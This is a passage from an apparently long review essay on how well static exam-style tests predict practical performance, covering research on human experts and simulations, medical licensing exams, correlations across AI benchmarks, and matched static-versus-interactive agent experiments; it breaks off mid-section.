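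These results are strong evidence about one kind of task, in which the judge receives a file and makes a single forecast of an outcome somebody else has chosen. In that respect, the task resembles a static test question. A formula for the length of a psychiatric stay can't take account of a patient who has stopped eating unless its designer made eating a variable. Kahneman and Klein accept that a formula needs an adequate list of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change, but decisions at a fire seldom meet all four requirements.

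The two traditions also judged experts by different standards. Naturalistic researchers usually identified experts by colleagues' opinions, while Meehl's successors compared experts with the best available formula. An experienced clinician can easily outperform a novice but still do worse than the formula.

### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors in intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein for documenting its successes. They expected to disagree when they began comparing their views, but they agreed that skilled intuition can develop only if two conditions are met.

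The first is a sufficiently regular environment, in which identifiable cues have stable relationships with later events or with the results of possible actions. A building about to collapse probably gives early signs. There are probably no such signs of a single share's future price, because traders would already have acted on them. A regular environment can also involve a good deal of chance. A skilled poker player loses many hands but still makes better bets than a beginner.

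The second condition is that people have an adequate opportunity to learn those regularities, through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions often came true.

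Firefighting meets the first condition better than the second. *Conditions for Normative Decision Making at the Fire Ground* (Krasuski, 2015) reports that the most experienced commander in Warsaw had commanded for a total of 1,256 hours, with feedback of middling quality. That is about 31 working weeks, compared with the 10,000 hours that Kahneman and Klein cite for chess masters. They point out that most skills take much less practice than chess, and that commanders also learn by imagining and discussing fires. Still, a commander can have a long career and get rather little practice at the most important decisions.

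Experts are also skilled at some parts of their jobs and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise and consider normal. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. In a 1992 review, the psychologist James Shanteau listed nurses, physicians and auditors both among the occupations with real expertise and among those without it. His good performers included livestock judges, soil judges and astronomers, and his poor ones included stockbrokers, court judges and psychiatrists. He associated good performance with judging things that don't change, among other features. But his lists can't isolate the effect of change, because the poor performers also tended to face unpredictable outcomes and get little useful feedback.

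Experts' confidence is a poor guide to which of their judgements to trust. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training with field tests and interviews. He felt that he knew the candidates and could predict how well each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt confident about each new candidate.

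### Simulated forest fires

Brehmer's firefighting simulation tests the second condition, because the experimenter can control how soon players see the results of their orders. Brehmer and Elg distinguish three kinds of delay in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*. Dead time is the wait before the fire begins to respond to an order. The time constant is how long the order takes to have its effect, including the crews' journey. An information delay is the time between that effect and the chief hearing of it. All three look alike to the chief, because nothing seems to change for a while after an order, but they call for different remedies. The chief should send more crews if the crews are slow, but if the reports are slow, the fire may already be out and more crews would be wasted.

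In Brehmer's firefighting experiments of the 1980s, players soon learned to cope with slow crews by sending many of them at once. They had much more trouble with dead time and late reports, possibly because they could watch the crews travel across the screen but had to infer the other delays. *Complex problem solving research in North America and Europe* (Funke and Frensch, 1995) likewise describes the effects of switching from immediate to delayed feedback as drastic, even when the task stays the same. *Learning in Dynamic Simulation Games* (Bakken, 1989) reports Brehmer's finding that the better players planned ahead by working out what the fire would be like later, while the weaker ones kept sending crews that arrived too late.

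Even the players who coped with slow crews may not have understood the delay. Brehmer and Nählinder (2004), in *Achieving what cannot be done*, gave ten students eight firefighting units and a map of 18 by 18 squares, and each student fought 28 fires. Some test fires started close to the units and needed only one unit, while others started far away and needed four by the time the units arrived. The students sent an average of 3.2 units to the near fires and 4.2 to the distant ones.

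The students lost only one square to each near fire, the lowest possible loss, but used three times the effort needed. They lost 5.7 squares to each distant fire, although correct orders from the starting positions would have kept the loss to four. They had moved nearly all their units into new positions before any fire broke out, apparently so they could treat every fire the same way. In a second experiment, with 40 students, those who had to keep their units in place until the fire started did worse and showed no sign of matching the number of units to the fire.

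Brehmer and Elg then tried to make the rule easier to learn. Their 46 students gave only the first orders for each of 60 fires and immediately found out whether those orders were the best possible. After a mistake, they had to watch the correct solution. They still did not learn how the delay worked, and tended to send more units than needed as a precaution. The practice session took only about 35 minutes, so the experiment doesn't rule out that prompt feedback could work with more practice.

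The students' workaround was sensible, and real fire services use it too. Many American cities place their fire stations so that a crew can reach any house within a set number of minutes. A written question about how far a fire will spread in two hours would measure the understanding these students lacked, but not their ability to rearrange the situation so that they needed less of that understanding.

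### The beer distribution game

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied delay in a supply chain by analysing a board game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each week, each player fills incoming orders and places an order with the next player up the chain. Beer takes at least three or four weeks to arrive. Holding a case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and owing a customer a case costs $1.00. Players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

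Customer demand changed only once in the game, rising from four cases a week to eight in week 5. Yet orders and stocks swung up and down in every game. Players let their stocks run out, ordered heavily and then ended up with far too much beer. By the time the small rise in demand reached the brewery, orders there peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. The teams' costs were on average ten times those of a simple ordering rule that had well-chosen settings and used no more information than the players had.

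Sterman found that a formula described most of the players' orders well, accounting for an average of 71% of their variation:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer already on order)

Orders can't fall below zero. The number α is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to make up in one week, and β is the share of the beer on its way that the player takes into account. The best value of β was 1, but the players' average was 0.34, and only five of the 44 exceeded two-thirds.

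In a simplified case, a player is 8 cases short, delivery takes four weeks, and α is 1. With β at 1, the player orders 8 extra cases once and waits. With β at 0, the player orders 8 extra cases every week until the first delivery, or 32 in all. With β at the average of 0.34, the player orders about 19 extra cases, more than double the shortage. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes because the first one hasn't come.

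Most players blamed the swings on outside events, although their own orders had caused them. A player who believes that customers are fickle will try to forecast demand better, which would not have helped here. Players learn the wrong lesson even though the game's environment is highly regular, because the feedback comes late and is mixed with the effects of other people's orders.

Goldberg's finding about consistency also holds in the game, but the effect is small. When Sterman replaced the players with formulas fitted to their own decisions, costs fell by about 5%, so inconsistency explains little of the tenfold excess in costs. The players' main problem was the poor rule they followed fairly consistently.

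The players included students and business executives, but not people with long practice at this particular system. Sterman discarded 37 of 48 games because the players' handwritten records contained too many errors. That could have biased the sample, but it probably wouldn't produce a tenfold difference, since the remaining players were the more careful record-keepers.

### Trainee anaesthetists in a staged crisis

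Professional training doesn't remove such difficulties. Jenny Rudolph studied 39 trainee anaesthetists who each managed the same simulated emergency, in which a mannequin patient became hard to ventilate during an operation. The cause was a plug of mucus in the breathing tube, but the obvious explanation was bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways. The usual drugs for bronchospasm didn't solve the problem.

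Rudolph sorted the trainees into four groups by how they handled the diagnosis. Two stalled and hardly pursued any explanation. Eleven fixated on a plausible but wrong diagnosis and kept treating it. Twenty-two, more than half, wandered from one diagnosis to another without testing any of them thoroughly. Only four adapted, pursuing a likely diagnosis through several steps of testing and treatment and giving it up when the patient didn't respond as expected.

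Anaesthetists learn early that a breathing tube can become blocked, so most of the trainees could presumably have picked that diagnosis from a list. In the simulator, they had to think of it themselves and find time to check for it while the patient's oxygen was falling.

Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll (2009), in *The Dynamics of Action-Oriented Problem Solving*, used these observations to build a computer model of the process. In the model, a doctor acts on the leading diagnosis, interprets what happens and meanwhile thinks of alternatives. Each step the doctor takes based on a diagnosis makes it seem more plausible, partly because the doctor interprets new information in light of it. If alternatives come to mind too slowly, the doctor fixates on the first diagnosis. If they come too quickly, the doctor abandons each diagnosis before a test can finish.

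Some stubbornness is therefore useful, and advice to keep an open mind could have made things worse for the 22 who wandered. A test for fixation alone would have missed them. The numbers come from trainees in a single scenario, so they can't show how common each pattern is among senior anaesthetists, but they show that people with similar training can fail the same case in opposite ways.

### Answering questions about a system and controlling it

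In their 1984 paper *On the Relationship Between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, the psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent compared people's ability to control a system with their ability to answer questions about it. In one task, participants ran a simulated sugar factory and tried to hold its output at a target by changing the number of workers. Output depended on the number of workers, the previous level of output, and a small random element. Afterwards, participants answered written questions about how the factory would respond in particular situations.

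Practice made people better at running the factory but no better at answering the questions. Verbal instruction alone improved their answers but not their control of the factory. Instruction did improve control when participants also had to explain their decisions aloud as they worked, so verbal knowledge could help, but participants needed something to make them apply it.

This is about as close as research on people comes to directly testing the report's question, and the written score was a poor predictor. Funke and Frensch caution that researchers disagree about what such results mean. The factory was also a small, strange system that participants had first seen that day, whereas a doctor has spent years connecting textbook knowledge with patients. Funke and Frensch also cite evidence that general intelligence, if measured appropriately, affects some aspects of performance on complex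 tasks, so Brehmer's doubts about intelligence tests seem somewhat too strong.

### Professional exams and professional work

In 1990 the American medical educator George Miller published a four-level scheme for assessing doctors that medical schools still use. A doctor who *knows* has the facts, and one who *knows how* can apply them to a case on paper. A doctor who *shows how* can perform under observation, for example with an actor playing a patient. The fourth level is what a doctor *does* in daily practice. Most static benchmarks for medical AI test the first two levels, while an employer cares about the fourth.

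The step from the third level to the fourth can be large. *Does Competence of General Practitioners Predict Their Performance?* (Rethans et al., 1991) compared how 36 Dutch family doctors treated trained actors under exam conditions and in their own surgeries, where the actors posed as ordinary patients. The doctors did more of what professional standards required in the exam than in their surgeries, and their total scores in the two settings had almost no correlation. A moderate correlation appeared when the researchers accounted for how long each consultation lasted and how efficiently the doctor used it.

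That adjustment suggests many of the doctors were leaving out things they knew how to do. A doctor with a full waiting room may skip a question that an examiner would reward, and is sometimes right to do so. The sample was also so small, at 36 doctors, that a true correlation of 0.3 could easily go undetected.

Larger studies have found that exam scores do predict patient outcomes. *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care* (Norcini et al., 2014) examined about 61,000 hospital stays for heart attack or heart failure in Pennsylvania. The roughly 2,500 doctors treating these patients had all graduated from medical schools outside the United States. The study compared deaths in hospital with the doctors' scores on the multiple-choice clinical knowledge part of the US licensing exam. After adjustment for severity of illness and for differences between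 doctors and between hospitals, a score one standard deviation higher (about 20 points) was associated with a 4% lower risk of death.

The 4% reduction in deaths is relative. If 10% of patients would otherwise die, 9.6% would die instead, or four fewer per 1,000 patients. The study had about 24 such patients per doctor, too few for anyone to notice the difference in one doctor's record, but the difference is considerable across a whole health system. The study was observational, and better-scoring doctors may have had advantages that the adjustments missed. Even so, it connects scores on a static test taken years earlier to whether patients lived, and most evaluations of any kind lack evidence of such a connection.

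*Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints to Medical Regulatory Authorities* (Tamblyn et al., 2007) followed 3,424 doctors who took the Canadian licensing exams in the 1990s and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, about 17% of them had received at least one complaint that the regulator investigated and considered valid. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication with actors playing patients had 38% more such complaints. On the written exam, only the score for clinical decision-making predicted complaints. The communication score still helped predict complaints after the researchers accounted for that written score.

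Complaints are an imperfect measure of quality, since many poorly treated patients never complain. But, as with the British general practitioners, the written exam predicted part of the doctors' later performance, and the test that involved some interaction predicted an additional part.

The correlations in these studies probably understate how well exam scores would predict performance among all candidates, because people who fail don't get to practise. Suppose exam scores would correlate at 0.6 with performance if everyone who sat the exam became a doctor. If the standard deviation of scores among those who pass is half that among all candidates, the correlation among practising doctors falls to about 0.35. An exam can therefore be good at keeping out the worst candidates even if its scores correlate only weakly with performance among licensed professionals.

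### From doctors to AI models

The same selection makes these results hard to transfer to AI. All the Pennsylvania doctors whom Norcini and colleagues compared had passed the exam and had also examined patients under supervision for years. The study could not include anyone with a high score and no clinical training, because the law doesn't let such a person treat heart attacks.

A person's exam score can indicate abilities that the exam doesn't test, because people usually have those abilities along with the knowledge. Medical students learn facts and also train on wards, and those who work hard at one probably tend to work hard at the other. All of them can see that a patient is turning grey, and they can remember what happened yesterday without any special setup. An AI model may have the knowledge without those abilities, or with a different mix of them. Krasuski, writing about the machines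 of 2015, thought that people were mostly still better at assessing a fire, but that computers were faster and more accurate at calculating how much water and equipment to send.

A simple calculation illustrates why an exam might predict performance less well for AI models than for doctors. Suppose that performance on a ward is the sum of exam knowledge and practical skill, that both matter equally, and that the exam measures knowledge perfectly. If the correlation between knowledge and skill is ρ, the exam's correlation with performance is √((1 + ρ)/2). Among doctors, ρ might be 0.6, which would give a correlation of 0.89. If knowledge and skill were uncorrelated among AI models, the exam's correlation with performance would still be 0.71, because knowledge is half of the job. It would fall to 0.5 if ρ were −0.5, as could happen if developers raised exam scores at the expense of practical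 skill.

The forecast of the level loses more accuracy. Suppose a model's exam knowledge is two standard deviations above the average doctor's. A doctor with that score would be expected to have practical skill 1.2 standard deviations above average, for a total of 3.2. If the model's practical skill is one standard deviation below the average doctor's, its total is 1, which is still better than the average doctor's 0 but far below the 3.2 predicted from its exam score. These numbers are invented, and real performance is seldom a simple sum. On a ward, a serious enough weakness in one ability can cancel a strength in the other, as when someone who knows many diseases never asks about the patient's symptoms.

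Kahneman and Klein's first condition, that the environment contain valid cues, applies to an AI model as much as to a person, since no amount of training can extract a forecast from cues that don't exist. Whether a model meets the second condition, practice with feedback, depends on how its developers trained it. Reading many accounts of emergencies is different from acting in them and finding out what happened. Developers can supply that practice in simulation, far faster than a fire service can.

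Human weaknesses don't automatically transfer to models either. Sterman's players lost track of beer they had already ordered, partly because they were watching their stock. A model whose harness lists every outstanding order at each step should be less likely to make that mistake, although it could still order too much. Researchers can't infer how often a model would fixate from the 11 trainees who did, but they could use the same case to test it. They would give the model a plausible first diagnosis, let the treatment fail, and see whether it checks the tube.

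## Correlations between question-answering scores and other tests across AI models

An exam predicts practical performance better when knowledge and practical skill go together, as they usually do in people. Researchers can check this directly in AI models, because developers and outside groups run the same models on dozens of tests. Models that score well on one test tend to score well on very different ones. This is the best evidence for static benchmarks, since it suggests that an exam can stand in for a more expensive practical trial.

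### One factor behind many tests

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, gathered the scores of 77 language models on eight benchmarks, ranging from general knowledge and common sense to mathematics and programming. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then further sums that capture what remains. The first sum captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. If the eight tests were unrelated and had equal spreads, the first sum would have captured little more than an eighth.

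The first component was roughly an average of all the test scores, so Ruan and his colleagues took it to represent general capability. Within each family of models, it rose steadily with the computing power used in training, a relationship researchers call a scaling law. This one was "observational" because it came from existing models, which saved the cost of training new ones.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single dominant factor across 156 models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyses a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses a much smaller sample and compares the result with human intelligence tests, where the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*,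 by the research group Epoch AI, reports a weaker first component, possibly because its tests were more varied and included video and computer use.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation captured by the first component or factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
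| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those created since 2023 | about half |

A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, so some models appear several times in Zhu's data.

These percentages mostly reflect how strongly the tests correlate with each other. If every pair of *k* tests had the same correlation *r*, the first component would capture (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variation. The average rank correlation in Zhu's data was 0.79, which for 12 tests gives 81%, close to the 79% he found. In a separate comparison of 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as its rank on another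 coding test does.

### Forecasting agent scores

Ruan and his colleagues also tried to predict how well models would perform as agents. They fitted this formula:

agent score = σ(β<sub>1</sub>*S*<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>*S*<sub>2</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>*S*<sub>3</sub> + α)

Here *S*<sub>1</sub> to *S*<sub>3</sub> are the model's three component scores, the β values and α are fitted numbers, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. They fitted the formula to only the weaker models, then used it to predict the scores of the best ones, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on a set of agent tasks called AgentBench, and GPT-4 on another called AgentBoard. The predictions were close, even though the weaker models had scored more than 10 points lower. The programming benchmark had a large weight in both formulas. Extrapolating that far is impressive, but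 the result rests on three predictions about two models that are now old.

A later, broader measure, Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, now combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where they apply it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)), where σ is the logistic function, *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because each model takes several benchmarks, all the values can be estimated together, which puts even models that never took the same benchmark on one scale.

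Ho and his colleagues then compared the index with the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a person. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the measure is based on 228 tasks, mostly in software, and that GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes. Ho and his colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

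The index includes some agent tests, so this figure slightly overstates how well static benchmarks predict. GPQA Diamond is a fairer example because it contains only very hard multiple-choice science questions. It accounted for 75% of the variation in time horizon, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87. The median across the 18 benchmarks with enough shared models was 62%. SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair real software faults, predicted the time horizon worse than guessing the average would have. The samples were small, but interactive tests evidently aren't always good predictors.

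Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tried to replace agent tests with cheaper questions. For each of four agent benchmarks, three in software and one in web research, they picked the 100 items from 19 non-agent benchmarks that best tracked agent scores. They then predicted each of 14 models' agent scores, including those of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, using items and formulas chosen from the other 13 models' results. The average error was 3.8 percentage points and the average rank correlation was 0.81. The predictions put 84% of pairs of models in the right order, at under 1% of the cost of the agent tests.

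Test items can predict performance on a task they don't resemble. Of the 100 items chosen to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, 65 tested image understanding, although the software repair task involves only text. Song and colleagues explain that these items separated the leading models most sharply. The forecast therefore works only while image understanding and software repair skills are correlated across models. Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors may grow for a new kind of model and recommend refitting the formula periodically.

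Several of the 14 models also had a close relative among the other 13, such as Claude Opus 4.5 for Opus 4.6. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, removed this help with prediction by leaving out one developer's whole family of models at a time. Their 15 models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled requests from simulated bank customers, played by DeepSeek V4 Pro, while following rules on identity checks and confirmation. The predictors were seven static scores for abilities such as knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and finding information in long documents.

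| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation with task scores | Average error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the other models | – | 8.5 |
| Seven static scores | 0.42 | 6.9 |
| Seven scores for behaviour during the tasks | 0.69 | 4.8 |
| Both sets | 0.78 | 4.6 |

The static scores helped predict the task scores only modestly. The behaviour scores covered steps such as planning, choosing actions and recovering from errors. They came from the same runs as the task scores, so they could not have been used to forecast those results, and part of their advantage over the static scores comes from sharing those runs.

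Guo and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro's static scores to predict that it would carry out the steps of the job better than the other 14 models, with 68.5 points. It scored 54.8 and came second to last. The three Claude models scored 5 to 8 points higher than predicted. The order of these gaps was stable when Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis on separate groups of tasks, so chance is unlikely to explain most of it.

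Song's forecasts were much better than Guo's, plausibly for several reasons. Song and colleagues chose individual questions to suit each target, could learn from related models, and mostly predicted performance on software work. Guo and colleagues used ready-made benchmark scores to predict how unfamiliar model families would perform at customer service. Someone using a benchmark table to predict how a new developer's model will handle customers is closer to Guo's situation.

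### General and clinical models

In a medical comparison published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, general-purpose models did better than specialised clinical tools on both static and more realistic tests. They scored higher on MedQA, the static test, and also did better on HealthBench, which scores replies to health conversations against criteria written by doctors, and on real clinicians' queries.

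This is useful evidence because developers of specialised tools might reasonably say that exams miss their products' strengths. But the agreement is only about how two types of system compare, and MedQA could get that right while ranking the general-purpose models in the wrong order. A clinician's query is also closer to an exam question than to caring for a patient over several days, because the clinician has already decided what to ask.

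### What the general factor leaves out

Epoch AI also examined the second component, which was barely distinguishable from noise. Its weights were positive for simulated office work, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio, and negative for understanding video and for the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" because five Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, scored highest on it. The five lowest scorers were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5.

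Thus, the largest difference between models that a single capability score missed was roughly how well they did on agent tasks compared with other tests. Agent scores mostly follow the general factor, but their departures from it depend on who made the model. Guo's bank-customer results fit this pattern. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) still found Claude models stronger in software than their overall index would suggest. Their weakness in mathematics had nearly disappeared in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so a developer's pattern of strengths and weaknesses can change within a few releases.

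Zhu tested directly whether work-like benchmarks measure something separate. Four of his 12 benchmarks stand in for paid or agent work, including GDPval, which covers professional tasks, and a banking test related to the one Guo used. These four correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another and did not form a factor of their own. But three factors predicted a left-out work benchmark slightly better than one did, reducing the average squared error by 0.037 on a scale where the scores' variance is 1. Predictions for the other eight benchmarks also improved, so summarizing a model with one number loses some information about all of them.

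Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one. Benchmark tables would look much the same in both worlds.

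If the deep explanation is right, a better exam score would mean a better agent no matter how the developer achieved it, whereas under the contingent explanation it would mean that only if the developer had also trained the model for agent tasks. Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent explanation, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training environments somewhat stronger evidence. A new benchmark of an unusual skill could help settle the question, but outsiders can't tell which skills are unusual for the models because they don't know what the models saw in training.

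### Release date as a common cause

Part of the correlation arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. Since September 2024, the leading score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year. METR's measurements run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to models released in 2026. Almost any test would rank GPT-2 XL below the 2026 models, so including both raises the correlation between any two such tests. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its own figures.

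Suppose scores on two tests are uncorrelated among models released at the same time, but release date accounts for half of the variation in each. Across all dates, their correlation will be √0.5 × √0.5 = 0.5. Now suppose the observed correlation is 0.79, with date again accounting for half of the variation in each test. The correlation after allowing for date is (0.79 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.58, which is still substantial.

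Zhu's results are in line with the second example. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in his main factor. When he removed the effect of date from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, the main factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5% to about 60%. Release date therefore explains a good part of the main factor but not most of it. Zhu adds that progress over time is real, so removing it doesn't correct an error. But a buyer who already knows the release dates learns something new only from the part of the factor that date doesn't explain.

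Krakauer analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks. The first component captured 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. He interprets the fall as specialisation, since some developers had begun training models to reason at length. The last figure is very weak evidence, as he acknowledges. With only four models, the first component would usually capture more than half of the variation even if the four tests were unrelated.

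### Correlation and the level of performance

Even when question-answering scores correlate perfectly with results on another test, they can greatly overstate or understate performance on it, and some benchmarks don't report absolute performance at all. The leaderboard Zhu used gives GDPval results as Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. These ratings show which models tend to beat others, but not whether any model's work is acceptable.

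Formulas like Song's do predict score levels, but only because Song and colleagues already had agent scores for 13 other models on the same tasks in the same harness. A hospital that wants to know how a model would manage its patients has no such earlier results. These studies also predict results on other tests, many of them in software with automatic scoring. Results with real users can be quite different. MedQA scores, for example, have not tracked how well people do when they consult the same models.

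Even with earlier results to go on, a strong correlation can leave wide error in the level. Ho and his colleagues converted their capability scale to time horizons with this formula:

time horizon in minutes = e<sup>3.69*C* − 4.58</sup>

GPT-5's estimated capability of 2.65 gives a predicted horizon of about three hours. The ten best models at the time were within about 0.2 units of each other, and a difference of 0.2 multiplies the predicted horizon by 2.1. An error of 0.2 in *C* would be hard to see on a chart that starts with the models of 2019, but it could raise the prediction from three hours to more than six.

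Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks taking 30 minutes. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. Time horizons are also usually reported at a 50% success rate, which would be far too low for many of the decisions that people might hand to an agent.

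### Saturation and the loss of ranking power

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Zhu cites a 2026 review by Akhtar and colleagues, which found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated and that older ones were more likely to be. Some benchmarks saturate faster than others because, as Epoch AI points out, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot when the benchmark's curve is steep. In the formula from Ho and his colleagues, a model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty scores 73% if the slope *a* is 1 but 98% if it is 4.

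Comparing only similar models weakens a correlation even if the relationship between the two tests hasn't changed. Statisticians call this restriction of range, and it is the same effect that weakens the link between exam scores and performance among doctors who have all passed. Suppose that a benchmark score *x* and a field score *y* are in standard units and have a correlation of *r* across all models. Then *y* = *rx* + *e*, where *e* is everything the benchmark doesn't capture and has a variance of 1 − *r*². Among a group of similar models, the benchmark scores have only *u* times the full spread. The part of *y* that the benchmark explains shrinks to a variance of *r*²*u*², while *e* stays as large as before. The correlation within the group is therefore:

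*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Suppose benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across all models since 2019 but only 4 points among the models a buyer is considering, so the ratio *u* is 0.2. If the correlation across all models is 0.9, the correlation among the buyer's models is 0.18/0.47, or about 0.38. If scores are roughly normal, the benchmark would put 86% of all pairs of models in the right order but only about 62% of pairs among the buyer's models, compared with 50% by chance.

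The formula assumes a straight-line relationship and equal scatter everywhere, and saturation tends to weaken the correlation more than the formula predicts. Near the ceiling, random error is large compared with the real differences between models. On the American part of MedQA, for example, a gap between 95% and 96% could easily be chance. The 100 items that Song and colleagues chose for SWE-bench Verified may illustrate the effect of a narrow range. Their predictions for that benchmark had the smallest average error of the four, 2.1 points, but also the lowest rank correlation, 0.67. When models' true scores are close together, predictions can easily have small errors and still rank the models poorly.

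A weak correlation among a few leading models doesn't prove that a static benchmark measures the wrong thing, because restriction of range can lower the correlation. If Guo's 15 models covered half of the full spread, their correlation of 0.42 would correspond to about 0.68 across all models. The lower figure is still the relevant one for a buyer choosing among current models.

### Contamination and tuning to the test

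*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) points out that attempts to remove test questions from training data are usually incomplete, so contamination is hard to avoid. Developers may also adjust their models to the details of a popular benchmark, sometimes without realising it, raising the score without improving the underlying ability.

A model that could answer 80% of a benchmark's questions without memorisation, but has memorised the answers to a random quarter of them, will score 85%. If every model had memorised the same share, all the scores would be too high but their ranking would not change. If only some had, those models would move up the ranking without being any better at the work. Tuning models to the test distorts scores in a similar way. It also makes old correlations less reliable, because a correlation measured on earlier models applies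 to a new one only if the new model's developer balanced test performance and practical skill in much the same way as the earlier developers did.

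## Experiments that give AI models the same task as a question and as an interaction

Correlations across models can't show why a model with a high exam score does badly as an agent, because the two tests usually differ in subject, difficulty and scoring as well as in form. A matched experiment gives the same model the same case twice, once as a question that supplies all the facts and once as an interactive task in which the model has to find the facts or wait for them. Models usually score lower on the interactive task, by anywhere from a few percentage points to nearly 70, depending on what the experimenters changed between the two forms. In some experiments, though, models scored lower on the question.

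### Judging an action and carrying it out

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeActBench, a benchmark of 656 invented cases from customer service, engineering, law and finance, research assistance, smart homes and healthcare administration. An action counts as supported only if the agent has already seen evidence for every fact that the action depends on. In the paper's leading example, an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge must first identify the charge, check that it is a duplicate and confirm that the rules allow a refund. If the agent looks up one charge and then refunds another, it fails, even if the two amounts are the same and the refund is correct.

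A program scores each run using the log of what the agent looked up and did. Human reviewers checked 300 of the program's verdicts on individual actions and disagreed with five.

Lin and colleagues tested two American models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and three Chinese ones, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They ran each model in a harness associated with its own family, such as Claude Code for Claude and Codex for GPT, and in a shared harness built with a toolkit called Inspect. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the ten combinations of model and harness.

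| Task | Cases | Lowest score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action | 86 | 77.9% | 97.7% |
| Investigate, then correctly take no action | 175 | 34.3% | 72.6% |
| Investigate, then take one action | 131 | 31.3% | 61.1% |
| Take a chain of actions, each depending on the one before | 132 | 12.1% | 65.2% |
| Take several actions with branching dependencies | 132 | 34.1% | 65.9% |

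On average, the ten configurations scored 93% when they judged a proposed action and 53% on the interactive cases, which is a large level error. There was also a rank error. GLM-5.2 in its ZCode harness shared the top score for judging actions but came last on the interactive cases, with 28.6%. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only about 0.24. Without GLM-5.2 in ZCode it would be 0.64, so this one configuration accounts for much of the rank error. Eight of the ten judging scores were also above 90%, where one or two answers can change a configuration's rank.

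### The same cases in both forms

The 86 judging cases were different from the 570 interactive ones and may have been easier, so Lin and colleagues ran three configurations on static and interactive versions of the same 100 single-action cases. In the static version, the agent received all the evidence and a proposed action, and had to say whether the action was permitted. In the interactive version, it had to find the evidence, work out the action and carry it out.

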